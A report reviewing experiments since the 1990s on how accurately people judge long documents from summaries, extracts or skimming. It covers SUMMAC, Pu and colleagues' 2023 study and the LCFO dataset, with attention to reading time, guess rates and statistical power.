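# How Well People Judge Long Texts from Summaries, Excerpts and Critiques When Time Is Short

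## Why people judge long texts from condensed versions, and how the loss is measured

People often have to judge a document that they have no time to read. They rely on a summary, a few quoted passages or somebody else's list of its faults, and may reach a different verdict than they would after a full reading. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run experiments to measure this risk. They give some people the whole document and others a shortened form, ask both groups the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers who built document-retrieval and summarizing software ran most of the early experiments, to learn whether a summary could save users time. Many of the recent ones come from AI laboratories and universities interested in how people can supervise AI systems.

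This report uses "readers" for the people who answer the questions, whom the papers call judges, labelers, annotators or workers. The full text is the original document. Condensed material is whatever readers get in place of the full text or as a guide to it. It can be a summary, an extract made of sentences copied from the original, short quoted snippets, arguments for and against an answer, or critiques, which are written comments that point out flaws.

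Researchers who evaluate summaries also face the problem of limited reading time. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models draft a summary of a long document, write quiz questions about the document and revise the summary based on the answers it supports. They scored the system automatically on film scripts, books and government reports. For the human evaluation, they used 20 recent papers on natural language processing instead, because they thought it "impractical for human judges to read the entire long documents from an unfamiliar domain". They recruited five PhD students who had published in that field. A student saw the paper and two summaries and chose the better summary.

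The workaround did not control for the length of the summaries. The new system's averaged 2,084 words, against 982 for those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the students remarked on the difference. When the researchers had GPT-4o shorten the longer summaries to an average of 1,573 words, the system's win rate against plain GPT-4o fell from 88% to 65%. Either the cut removed things the students valued, or they had preferred the originals partly for their length. Win rates alone cannot show which, because the comparison had no correct answer to check the students against.

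In AI development, this difficulty affects training as well as evaluation. Developers train language models partly on human judgments, by having people compare two outputs and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. If people approve of a summary that sounds right but misreports the book, training rewards the misreport. A summary of a novel is harder to check than a short answer because the novel takes about 12 hours to read, according to an estimate in a 2021 OpenAI study. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. In many proposals, models do part of the checking by summarizing, quoting evidence, arguing opposite sides or listing flaws, and a person makes the final judgment.

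Long texts are convenient for testing how well people judge with the help of summaries, excerpts or critiques. A researcher can establish the right answer by having someone read the whole text slowly, then count how often hurried readers with this help reach the same answer. This check is not possible for tasks that no expert can do.

### How long reading takes

The standard estimate of reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. A 5,000-word text therefore takes 21 minutes at the average speed, and between 17 and 29 minutes across the usual range. In 90 seconds, the average reader gets through 357 words, or 7% of the text. These extrapolations are reasonable because Brysbaert found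 no sign that people read faster in short tests than in long ones.

If anything, these figures overstate how fast people read when they have to answer questions. Most participants were university students, and in one study the students read 248 words a minute while people from the wider community read 218. Brysbaert also left out experiments in which people studied a text to retrieve facts from it, which is close to what many reader studies ask people to do. The reading researcher R. P. Carver put the speed for passing a multiple-choice test at 200 words a minute, or 25 minutes for 5,000 words.

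Carver estimated that people skim at 450 words a minute and scan, or look for particular words, at 650. Brysbaert doubts that readers have as many distinct speeds as Carver thought, but even at the scanning speed a reader covers less than a fifth of a 5,000-word text in 90 seconds. The limit comes largely from the eyes, which take in text only during brief stops, about four a second, and see seven or eight letters clearly at each. Mark Seidenberg's rough calculation, which Brysbaert reproduces, multiplies seven letters by 240 stops to get 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words if a word and its space take up six. A 2016 review of speed reading by Rayner and others, which Brysbaert also draws on, concluded that nobody can read at more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, a reader would see only 30% of the text in 90 seconds, and some studies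 allow less time. In QuALITY, a set of questions on long texts, hurried readers had 45 seconds.

Condensed material also takes time to read. One of the long summaries in the study by Wang and colleagues and a GPT-4o summary of the same paper total about 3,000 words, or 13 minutes of reading before the student opens the paper.

### What skimmers keep and miss

The simplest way to save time is to give people the full text and let them skim it, but early experiments found that people skim with little skill. In 1982, Masson had people go through texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judge whether statements agreed with what they had read. As speed rose, accuracy fell about equally for important points, minor details and inferences. Three later studies, with passages of about 500 words or fewer, also found no evidence that skimmers lose less of the important content than of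 the rest.

Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, suspected that such short texts gave readers no chance to choose which parts to read. They adapted two *Scientific American* articles, on hypnosis and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, each a little over 3,000 words long and spread over 11 pages with headings. Students had just over five minutes, so reading everything would have taken 600 words a minute. Skimmers could move freely through the text. Comparison readers had the same time but could see only half of the text, which they read straight through at their normal pace. Everyone then marked 54 statements about the whole article as true or false, without access to the text.

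Duggan and Payne ran four such experiments with 32 students each. They scored them with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells true statements from false ones, apart from any general leaning towards "true" or "false". A score of zero means that the person cannot tell them apart at all. The scores for statements about the articles' important ideas were:

| Experiment | What the comparison readers could see | Skimmers' d′ | Comparison readers' d′ |
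|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| 2 | First or second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 (first halves), 1.21 (second halves) |
| 3A | Half of a website-like version with few links | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 3B | Half of a website-like version with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 |

In experiments 1 and 3B, skimming gave a reliable advantage over reading half the article, but only for important ideas. Skimmers did no better on minor details or inferences. Readers in experiment 2 did about as well with half of every paragraph as with a free choice of what to read, so the benefit of skimming seems to come mostly from spreading attention over the whole document, and less from skill at finding the important passages.

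Eye-tracking data from the second experiment fit this. Skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph, the top of each page and the early pages. Duggan and Payne explain the pattern as satisficing, in which the reader continues until a paragraph yields too little new information, then jumps to the start of the next. In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), they reexamined the same eye movements and concluded that readers could direct their attention to the most important information and remembered the meaning better as a result. This is a more positive conclusion about skimming than their 2009 one, though it rests on the same group of students.

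In the first experiment, skimmers were also more inclined to answer "true" whatever the statement, a tendency that would let errors through if they served as judges. They accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% for the half-text readers. The same tendency appeared in experiment 3A but not reliably in the other two.

The students answered from memory and did not know the questions in advance. A reader who knows the question and still has the text can search for the answer, which is easier when the answer is in one place. The results therefore probably apply better to judging a document overall than to looking up a single fact.

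### The parts of a reader study

In a reader study, researchers assign readers to different conditions and compare the results. In the full-text condition, people have the original and, ideally, enough time to read it. In the condensed condition, they have the summary, snippets or arguments under test. In the no-text condition, they have only the questions. Few studies run all three, and leaving one out limits what researchers can conclude from the others.

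Researchers need to handle reading time as carefully as the text itself. Some cap it, and others let readers take as long as they like and record the time. If only the readers of condensed material face a cap, the gap between them and full-text readers combines the effects of missing text and hurry. *Text Skimming* avoids this by giving both groups the same amount of time, but it doesn't measure how well an unhurried reader would have done.

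An answer counts as correct if it matches the gold answer, which is usually one that people who read the full text agreed on. Because some gold answers are wrong and some questions are ambiguous, even careful readers of the full text seldom score 100%. The loss from condensing is therefore better measured against their actual score than against 100%.

What readers have to do falls into three kinds:

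- Answering questions, mostly multiple-choice. The guess rate, which is the accuracy to expect from pure guessing, is 50% with two options and 25% with four.
- Sorting or comparing texts, for example deciding which documents bear on a topic. Guessing is harder to pin down here. If eight documents in ten are irrelevant, a reader who rejects every one of them scores 80% without reading a word.
- Rating quality on a scale. There is no list of options and so no simple guess rate. Researchers look instead at how closely the ratings agree with those of people who read the full text.

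### The share kept

Raw accuracy makes condensed material look better than it is, because part of every score comes from luck. The share kept removes the luck from both scores before it compares them:

share kept = (condensed accuracy − guess rate) / (full-text accuracy − guess rate)

Suppose, with invented figures, that readers of a summary answer 74% of two-option questions correctly and readers of the full text answer 94%. Guessing would give 50%, so readers of the summary scored 24 points above chance and readers of the full text scored 44 points above it. The summary therefore kept 24/44, or about 55%, of the gain from reading the full text. Dividing 74 by 94 gives 79%, which understates the loss because both scores include points that guessing would give. With four-option questions, guessing would give only 25%, so the same two scores would mean that the summary kept 49/69, or about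 71%, of the gain.

This number is imprecise in small studies. If each group in the example had given 100 independent answers, sampling error alone would give the 55% a 95% range of roughly 34% to 75%. The range is wider when readers of the full text score only slightly above chance, because the divisor is then small.

Without a full-text condition, it is impossible to calculate how much of the benefit of full reading people keep when they read less. In Duggan and Payne's first experiment, skimmers accepted 83% of the true statements about important ideas and wrongly accepted 28% of the false ones. The test had equal numbers of each, so their accuracy was 77.5%, which is 27.5 points above guessing. If unhurried readers of the whole article had scored 95%, the skimmers would have kept 61% of the gain from reading. If the test had been so hard that unhurried readers scored only 80%, the skimmers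 would have kept 92%. The experiment shows that skimming beats reading an arbitrary half of the article, but it does not measure how much skimming loses compared with reading all of it.

A no-text condition, in which people answer the questions without reading anything, corrects for what they already know. The guess rate assumes that a person without the text knows nothing, but a student who has heard of hypnosis can reject some false statements about it unaided. Suppose that people with no text had scored 60% in the invented example. The summary would then have added only 14 points and the full text 34, so the summary would have provided 41% of the full text's gain. A high no-text score can also reveal badly written questions, such as ones where the correct option is usually the longest.

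## Extracts and abstracts in place of full texts: two experiments from the 1990s

By the late 1980s computers could pick sentences out of a document and print them as a short extract. Business researchers hoped this would help managers who received more text than they could read. *Supporting environmental scanning and organizational communication with the processing of text* (Morris, 1988) tested computer condensing on students in a laboratory. *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance* (Morris, Kasper and Adams, 1992) reported a controlled comparison of extracts with full texts.

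One experiment used an American admission test for graduate management courses. Readers answered its questions with the original text, extracts of varying length, an abstract written by a person, or no text at all. A fairly simple algorithm chose the sentences for the extracts. The design separated the effect of condensing from differences between passages and between readers.

Morris and colleagues found no difference in comprehension between the condensed forms and the original. They concluded that a simple extract could capture enough for the reader to perform "as if he or she had read the original". Earlier research had made this plausible. In *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, Reder and Anderson (1980) had compared college textbook chapters with summaries of their main points, and the summaries had a consistent advantage after 20 minutes, a week and 6 to 12 months. Those studies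 concerned what people remember of a chapter, though, whereas an exam question can depend on any sentence in the passage.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, note that people can answer some reading questions correctly without the passage, even on a carefully built test such as the SAT, the US college entrance exam. If many of an experiment's questions are like that, readers of extracts and readers of full texts will score about the same. The no-text condition of Morris and colleagues is a check on this, but Spärck Jones (2007), in *Automatic summarising*, a review of the field, points out that they did not discuss how their type of question affected what the result meant.

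### Why a null result does not prove equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two conditions were equal. When the result is not significant, the researchers have not ruled out equality. The conditions may be equal, or the experiment may have had too few readers to detect a difference.

A Swedish experiment modelled on the 1992 test did detect one some twenty years later. Johansson, Danielsson and Jönsson, in *Human evaluation of extraction based summaries*, used reading passages from Sweden's national university entrance test. A program cut each passage from about 1,000 words to between 308 and 410 by selecting sentences. Each of 60 students worked under all three conditions. They saw the questions first, then read the text if they had one, then answered.

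| Condition | Mean number of correct answers | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.62 | 338 seconds |
| Extract | 2.20 | 154 seconds |
| No text | 1.30 | – |

Students who read the extract gave significantly fewer correct answers than students who read the full text, and significantly more than students who had no text. Johansson and colleagues put the loss at 10.5% and consider it acceptable for a text with 70% of its words missing. Their percentage fits a test of four questions per text, since the gap was 0.42 answers. The loss looks larger when compared with what reading added. The full text raised the score by 1.32 answers over guessing without a text, and the extract raised it by 0.90, or 68% as much.

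The Swedish scores also suggest how easily a smaller study could miss such a loss. If one group of 20 students read a full text and another group of 20 read an extract, and their scores were as spread out as these, a standard test would find a real gap of 0.42 answers significant only about one time in four. Researchers would need about 95 students in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. Johansson and colleagues managed with 60 because they compared each student's own scores instead of comparing separate groups.

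To support a claim of equality, researchers have to name in advance the largest loss they would tolerate, then test enough readers to rule out a larger one. Morris and colleagues reported that they found no difference, which does not meet that standard. According to Johansson and colleagues, the human-written abstracts came out best in the 1992 experiment, but not by a significant margin either, and that does not show that the human abstracts and the computer extracts were equally good.

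The Swedish students read the originals at roughly 180 words a minute, near Carver's estimate for people preparing to take a test, but the extracts at only roughly 140, so they did not save time in proportion to the words left out. They also found the extracts harder to understand. When asked whether the text lacked information they needed for the questions, they rated the extracts 4.55 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.25, with higher scores meaning more was missing.

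### The US government's evaluation of 1998

In May 1998 the US government completed a much larger test, the TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation, or SUMMAC. It covered sixteen summarizing systems from companies and universities, and their developers did not run the evaluation. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that 51 professional information analysts took part, for 16 to 20 hours each. The documents came from newspapers and were 300 to 2,700 words long.

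In the first task, analysts decided whether a document was relevant to a topic, as they would when going through search results. The evaluators chose 20 topics and took 50 documents for each from the top results of a search system. An analyst saw a description of the topic and either the full document or a condensed version, without being told which, and marked the text relevant or irrelevant. The answers counted as correct came from the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), an earlier series of government-run search evaluations whose assessors had judged the full documents. The summarizing systems were given the topic and could choose sentences to suit it.

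In the second task, analysts assigned each document to one of five categories or to "none of the above". The systems did not know the categories this time, so they had to produce general summaries.

Both tasks had the same four conditions: the full text, a summary of at most 10% of its length, a summary of whatever length the system's developers thought best, and the first 10% of the document. The evaluators measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines precision, the proportion of the documents an analyst accepted that were relevant, and recall, the proportion of the relevant documents that the analyst accepted. The F-score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high.

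| Condition | Relevance: seconds per decision | Relevance: F-score | Sorting: seconds per decision | Sorting: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 58.9 | 0.67 | 43.1 | 0.50 |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| Summary of at most 10% | 19.8 | 0.53 | 25.5 | 0.43 |
| First 10% of the document | 23.2 | 0.42 | 27.4 | 0.03 |

The score of 0.03 is the product of a software bug, which gave every analyst the same 20 unusually poor openings.

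### Did summaries halve the time at no cost?

Mani and colleagues concluded that summaries as short as 17% of the full text sped up decisions "by almost a factor of 2" with no significant loss of accuracy. NIST's official overview, *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000), reports that summaries cut the time needed by 50% for relevance decisions and 40% for sorting, but the average times in the table amount to reductions of 44% and 41%.

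Neither length of summary saved time without a significant loss of accuracy in both tasks. In the relevance task, summaries with no length limit saved 44% of the time without a significant loss, while the 10% summaries saved two thirds of the time but were significantly less accurate. In the sorting task, the 10% summaries saved time without a significant loss, and the longer ones saved no time. Someone who expected summaries to halve reading time without reducing accuracy would need to know beforehand which length suited the task.

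The losses that were not statistically significant could also be sizeable. Mani and colleagues used a test that compares several conditions at once, and in the relevance task two F-scores had to differ by 0.10 for the difference to be significant. Analysts with the longer summaries scored 0.03 below those with the full text. Adding and subtracting 0.10 gives a rough range for the true difference, from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.07. The largest loss in that range is close to the 0.14 loss with the 10% summaries, which was significant. In the sorting task the threshold was 0.09 and the loss with the 10% summaries was 0.07, so the range runs from a loss of 0.16, nearly a third of the full-text score, to a gain of 0.02.

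Part of this uncertainty comes from how the evaluators divided the work. Each analyst judged 480 summaries of each kind but only 20 full texts. With 21 analysts on the relevance task, the full-text average rests on 420 decisions, against more than 10,000 for each kind of summary. The evaluators considered this enough to detect the effects they expected. However, the comparison people remember, between summaries and full texts, was less precise than the comparison among the sixteen systems.

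### How accurate analysts were with the full text

In the relevance task, the analysts judged only 66% of the documents correctly even when they had the full text. About 64% of the documents were relevant, so an analyst who accepted every one without reading it would have been right almost as often. That analyst would also have earned a higher F-score, 0.78 compared with 0.67 for the analysts who read the full texts, because the F-score gives no credit for rejecting an irrelevant document.

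The counts Mani and colleagues published allow a fairer comparison. The table below shows how often analysts accepted relevant and irrelevant documents, calculated from those counts, and the resulting d′, the measure Duggan and Payne used for their skimmers.

| Condition | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Summary of any length | 56% | 22% | 0.9 |
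| Summary of at most 10% | 44% | 18% | 0.7 |
| First 10% of the document | 31% | 13% | 0.6 |

Analysts could tell relevant from irrelevant documents in every condition, but as the text got shorter they did so less well and became more reluctant to judge a document relevant. Duggan and Payne's skimmers sometimes leaned towards "true", but these analysts leaned towards "irrelevant", presumably because they rejected a document when they saw nothing in it about their topic. Most of the errors were relevant documents that analysts had rejected, and Mani and colleagues also conclude that this happened because the summaries left out the relevant parts.

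How much that matters depends on the analyst's job. An analyst who has to find every relevant document would miss many more with the 10% summaries, since analysts missed 56% of the relevant documents using them, compared with 41% using the full texts. The same summaries look much better for an analyst who has a fixed number of hours and more articles than they could ever read. At the measured speeds, and with the same mix of documents, that analyst would find about 23 relevant documents an hour from full texts, 38 from the longer summaries and 49 from the 10% summaries.

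The full-text analysts were also in a hurry. At Brysbaert's average speed, a person reads about 234 words in 59 seconds, and the shortest documents had about 300. Most analysts must have skimmed, or stopped once they had decided. SUMMAC therefore compared summaries with quick looks at full articles, and careful reading might have set a higher standard.

Other evidence suggests that this standard was unreliable. The evaluators had separate groups of analysts judge the same full texts to see how often people agreed. Pairs of analysts agreed on 69% of the relevance decisions and 56% of the sorting decisions. All 14 analysts in the relevance group agreed on only 17% of the documents. In the earlier exercise, pairs of TREC assessors had agreed 88% of the time. Mani and colleagues suggest that those assessors agreed more often because they had years of experience with the task, or because their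 documents were more clear-cut.

Spärck Jones raises a related objection to such studies. If one person judges the summary and another judges the full text, some of the gap between their judgments comes from differences between the people. But if the same person judges both, the first reading may influence the second. SUMMAC's full-text condition helps, because analysts who read summaries and those who read full documents were scored against the same gold answers. It doesn't remove the disagreement among analysts, which makes any loss from condensing harder to see.

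### What copying sentences rules out

Most of the sixteen systems only selected passages from the source, as was usual for software at the time. The University of Pennsylvania's system also replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, and it and New Mexico State University's shortened some sentences. A sentence copied word for word cannot make a claim that is missing from the original, so the analysts ran almost no risk of reading an invented statement. A language model that writes a summary in its own words can introduce one, and neither SUMMAC nor the 1992 experiment shows how readers cope with that.

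Copying sentences from the source does not prevent omissions, which caused most of the accuracy loss in SUMMAC. An extract can also mislead by the order of its sentences. Suppose an article about two ministers contains the sentence "He resigned in March." If an extract places it after a sentence about the other minister, every word is accurate but the reader will think the wrong man resigned. Spärck Jones notes more generally that a summary can suggest links between people or things that do not hold in the source, and that summaries written by people can have similar defects. The analysts seldom complained about the language, though an intelligible text can still lack the one fact that would have changed the decision. They called 99% of the full texts intelligible, 93% of the longer summaries and 83% of the 10% summaries.

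### Why relevance takes less text than detailed questions

An analyst needs only one passage about prison overcrowding to decide that an article is relevant to the topic. An article usually returns to its subject many times, so an extract can omit most of these passages and still include one. But the answer to a question about a detail, such as the name of a prison, may appear in only one sentence, and a reader cannot find it if the extract omits that sentence.

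*A Re-Evaluation of Machine-Generated Abstracts* (1960) had already reported this contrast. It divided 25 people into five matched groups. One group received the complete text of a set of documents, and each of the others received a different kind of guide to them. The groups did not differ much in how well they picked out relevant documents, but the group with the complete text did significantly better on a 72-question exam. With only five people in each group, the similarity on relevance is weak evidence, whereas the difference on the exam was large enough to show up even with so few. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, also found that how much people lose by relying on summaries depends on the task, and *Extrinsic Evaluation of Automatic Metrics for Summarization* again reports that people can save time on relevance decisions without losing accuracy.

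SUMMAC's documents also suited the relevance task because they were newspaper stories, which tend to be short and to put the main point first. *SUMMAC* (Mani, Klein and colleagues, 2002), the longer account of the evaluation, limits its claim about relevance decisions to news articles. Even so, analysts who saw the first 10% of each document scored 0.42, while those who saw a summary of the same length, chosen to fit the topic, scored 0.53. The saving therefore depended partly on software that selected text to fit the analyst's topic, an advantage that readers don't have when they bring their own questions to a general summary.

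SUMMAC's third task came closest to testing summaries on detailed questions. The evaluators chose three topics and 30 relevant documents for each. One evaluator per topic wrote questions about information that any relevant document should contain. For a topic on break-ins to computer networks, the questions were who the hacker was, how the hacker got in, what the target was, what the hacker achieved and when it happened. The evaluator then marked the passages in each document that answered the questions and checked whether those passages appeared in the summaries. A summary earned full credit for an answer with enough context and partial credit for one with too little. The summarization systems received the topic but not the questions.

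One of the documents shows how the two kinds of task differ. It was about a graduate student whose virus had clogged about 6,000 university and military computers. The first sentence linked a student to a virus that had disrupted computers across the country the month before, which strongly suggested that the story was relevant. A later sentence gave the number of computers and mentioned that some were military. Readers could not answer the question about the target from a summary that left out that sentence.

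The summaries that earned the most credit were the longest, at 35% to 40% of the original, at least twice the 17% at which Mani and colleagues found no significant loss in relevance decisions. However, the evaluators in the third task only checked whether the summaries contained the answers. No analyst had to find or use those answers, so the task produced no decision times and no measure of how many questions a hurried analyst would have answered correctly. A program that measured the overlap between a summary and the marked passages gave almost the same scores as the evaluators, with a correlation above 0.97.

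## Summaries tested on answering, sorting and comparing

In SUMMAC's third task, evaluators checked whether summaries contained the answers to questions, but no analyst had to answer them. In 2023, Pu and colleagues had people answer questions using summaries. They also had people sort news articles by subject and judge how similar two articles were, tasks for which a general impression might be enough.

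Pu and colleagues used 100 articles for the questions, another 100 for the sorting and 100 pairs for the comparisons. Each article came in ten versions: the full text, a summary by a person and summaries from eight computer systems. Two of the systems copied sentences from the article: Lead-n took the first few, and LexRank chose the ones most similar to the rest. The other six, BART, Pegasus, BRIO, T5, T0 and GPT-3, were language models that could write their own sentences. Newer models have since replaced all of them. They trimmed every summary to roughly the length of the human ones so that no system could gain by writing more.

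The readers were 20 graduate students aged 22 to 26 who spoke English well as a second language. Ten answered questions that the researchers wrote from the full articles. The other ten did the sorting and the comparisons, and answered a separate set of questions written from the human summaries. In each task, a student worked through 100 items, ten in each version, and never saw two versions of the same article. The website timed the students and blocked text searches, so those with the full article had to find each answer by eye.

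For each article, students wrote short answers to four questions. In the sorting task they chose from 11 subject tags, and in the comparison task they scored similarity from 1 to 4. The table gives the average for the eight systems, and its question-answering results use the questions written from the full articles.

| Task | Measure | Full text | Human summary | Average of eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
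| Answering | Answers matching the gold answer exactly | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| Answering | Seconds | 212 | 83 | 89 |
| Sorting | Correct tagging decisions | 88.3% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Sorting | Seconds | 73 | 34 | 29 |
| Comparing | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Comparing | Seconds | 38 | 20 | 22 |

### What the questions cost

Summaries more than halved the time for answering and sorting and cut it by over 40% for comparing, but students answered far fewer questions correctly. They had to write their answers, so lucky guesses were rare. Dividing accuracy with a summary by accuracy with the full article therefore gives roughly the share of accuracy kept. That share was 54% for the human summaries, 47% for the average system and 61% for BRIO, the highest of all. Even students with the full article matched the correct answer exactly only half the time, but a looser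 score that gives credit for overlapping words produces almost the same shares.

Students did worse with summaries mainly because they left more questions unanswered. They attempted 89% of the questions with the full article, 54% with the human summary and 47% with the average system summary. Their answers matched the gold answer 57%, 51% and 50% of the time, respectively, so the error rate on attempted questions rose only slightly. People who know that they lack a fact can go back to the article for it. A multiple-choice test that requires an answer to every question would hide the difference between not knowing and being mistaken.

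One story in the study, about a man who went missing after his wife's death, shows what some summaries left out. BRIO's summary gave his name, his age and the dates when he disappeared and when police recovered his body. GPT-3's summary called him "a man" and gave no date. Readers could learn what the story was about from either summary, but only BRIO's would help them answer a question about when it happened. The models trained on news summaries tended to include such details, whereas GPT-3, which worked from an instruction alone, wrote in more general terms. GPT-3 ranked second in the sorting task and second to last in the question-answering task.

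Pu and colleagues argue that summaries are worthwhile overall because the time they save outweighs the accuracy they lose. By their figures, students gave about 0.57 exact answers a minute from full articles and 0.64 from the average system's summaries. This gain is small and, as in SUMMAC, helps only people with more articles than they have time to read. Someone with one question about one article is usually better off reading the article.

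### How strong the results for sorting and comparing are

For the other two tasks, Pu and colleagues conclude that students worked faster and did better with summaries. They suggest that the extra information in a full article can interfere with an overall judgment. Students tended to put more tags, both right and wrong, on the full articles.

The time savings are clear, but the gains in accuracy are doubtful. All ten published sorting scores are multiples of 1/1,100, which suggests that the researchers counted a separate yes-or-no decision for each of 11 tags on each of 100 articles. Every article had at least one correct tag, so a student who ticked nothing could have scored up to 91%, about the same as the best result in the table. Full articles and the average system differed by ten of the 1,100 decisions. This is good evidence that summaries did no serious harm to accuracy, but only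 weak evidence that they improved it.

In the comparison task, students did worse on average with the systems' summaries than with the full articles. Only BRIO, T0 and GPT-3 summaries led to better results than the full text. The other five systems did worse, and Lead-n was the worst, with an error of 1.43. Human summaries appeared to help, since students' scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gold scores, compared with 0.62 with the full text. But with 100 pairs in each condition, a gap that size would appear by chance about three times in ten.

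As in SUMMAC, the students with the full text looked at it only briefly. They spent 38 seconds on a pair of news articles in their second language. An average reader can read about 150 words in that time.

A summary's usefulness for one task was a poor predictor of its usefulness for another. LexRank's summaries led to the fewest exact answers, 15%, but did better than the full text on sorting. Pu and colleagues also compared the students' results with ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Across the eight systems, the simplest version of ROUGE correlated at 0.91 with the looser question-answering score, but at only 0.56 with the sorting results and 0.40 with the comparison results. A developer who chose a summarizer by its ROUGE score would probably get one that is good for answering questions, but it might be poor for sorting.

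### Questions written from the summary

The second set of questions in the 2023 study, the one written from the human summaries, reversed the ranking:

| Source of the questions | Full text | Human summary | Average of eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| The human summary | 32% | 54% | 18% |

Both rows show exact answers about the same 100 articles. On the first set of questions, readers of the human summaries scored about half as high as readers of the full articles. On the second, readers of the same summaries scored two thirds higher than readers of the articles, because both the questions and the gold answers came from the summaries. Pu and colleagues explain that students with the full article sometimes lost a point for an answer the article supported because the summary didn't contain it.

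This circularity is easy to introduce by accident, because writing questions from a short summary is much quicker than writing them from a long text. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, built it into both the training and the testing of a program that summarizes news stories by highlighting passages. During training, they rewarded the program when the highlighted words helped a model answer fill-in-the-blank questions, which they made by deleting a word from a sentence in a human-written abstract of the story.

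The human test used 80 CNN stories, split evenly among four kinds of summary. Five crowd workers answered three such questions about each story.

| Summary shown | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstract | 87.3% | 69.5 |
| Program trained with question rewards | 62.3% | 95.0 |
| Same program without question rewards | 53.7% | 87.9 |
| Rival program that writes its own sentences | 52.3% | 100.9 |

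The human abstracts' 25-point lead is almost no evidence of how well they represented the stories, because a worker who had the abstract could find the sentence with the gap and copy the missing word. The 13% of answers that were still wrong probably reflect how carefully the workers did the job. The reward-trained program's lead is also less impressive than it looks, since its training had prepared it for this sort of question. Because no group answered from the story alone, the test can't show whether the highlighting helped.

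Arumae and Liu also had software answer the questions. When the missing word was a name, the software was right 16% of the time with no text, 46% with the full story and 54% with an extract made of the story's words that also appeared in the human abstract. The questions came from the same abstract, which would have given the extract an advantage even if Arumae and Liu are right that answers are easier to find in a short, well-chosen text. Questions where the missing word was the main verb of a sentence hardly test reading, since the software scored 34.9% on them with no text and 35.7% with the whole story.

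A researcher avoids the problem by writing the questions from the full text, preferably before seeing any summary. Then a fact the summary leaves out is as likely to be asked about as one it keeps.

### How the loss grows as the summary shrinks

Pu and colleagues tested summaries of only one length, but *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for comparing several lengths. Professional writers and editors read 252 documents averaging about 4,800 words, including court opinions, short stories, television scripts, journal articles and government reports. For each document, they wrote three summaries, at roughly 20%, 10% and 5% of the original length, and about 15 questions with answers. They then marked which summaries contained each answer.

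One published example, a 5,411-word report for the US Congress on electronic payments, shows the pattern:

| Summary length | Questions the summary answers | Approximate reading time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 of 15 | 4.5 minutes |
| 10% | 12 of 15 | 2.3 minutes |
| 5% | 6 of 15 | 1.1 minutes |

Halving the summary removed three answers, and halving it again removed six more. The shortest summary still explained that FedNow was an instant payment system the US central bank planned to run. But it left out the objection, included in the 10% summary, that FedNow might discourage private companies from building similar systems. People who read only the shortest version could have described the plan, but would have had no argument against it if asked to judge it.

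This is a single document, and the score of 15 out of 15 comes from the instructions. Costa-jussà and colleagues told the writers to ask about points that appeared in their summaries and suggested consulting the longest one, so that summary was almost certain to answer every question. The marks can show how much more a 5% summary loses than a 20% one, but not how much the 20% summary loses compared with the full text. As in SUMMAC's third task, the marks record only whether an answer was present. Costa-jussà and colleagues leave using the questions to score model summaries for later work.

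For each set of three summaries, Costa-jussà and colleagues had annotators read the source document and score each summary from 0 to 10. The average score for human-written summaries fell from 7.78 at the longest length to 7.44 at the middle length and 6.61 at the shortest. Scores for summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly changed, at 7.52, 7.50 and 7.25. They conclude that the model did better than people at short summaries.

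Part of that advantage may come from the length instructions. The prompt let the model exceed the target length by up to 200 words. For a 5,000-word document, this allowed 450 words at the shortest setting, where the writers aimed for about 250, and 1,200 words instead of 1,000 at the longest. The model's lead was largest at the shortest setting, where the allowance was greatest in proportion to the target.

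### Decisions made from model summaries

Outside a laboratory, people usually read a summary to decide something, such as which papers to open or which product to buy. Some recent experiments have tested language models' summaries in such settings, but fewer have had a correct answer to check readers' decisions against.

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's summary of the top five results, placed above the usual list in a search engine for social science. Thirty social scientists and students each did two ten-minute searches, one with the summary and one without, and bookmarked the results they thought relevant. One search was on a topic they knew and the other on a topic the researchers set.

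The summary made no statistically significant difference on any of the four main measures. Participants reported a slightly lower workload with it (24 against 29 on a 100-point scale) and slightly more confidence in choosing what to explore (5.43 against 5.13 on a 7-point scale). In a follow-up analysis of the six components of workload, mental demand was about 10 points lower with the summary. Schott and colleagues rightly label this result exploratory, since its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. On average, participants opened 3.8 results with the summary and 4.7 without it, and bookmarked 5.0 with it and 5.9 without, but neither difference was significant. With 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

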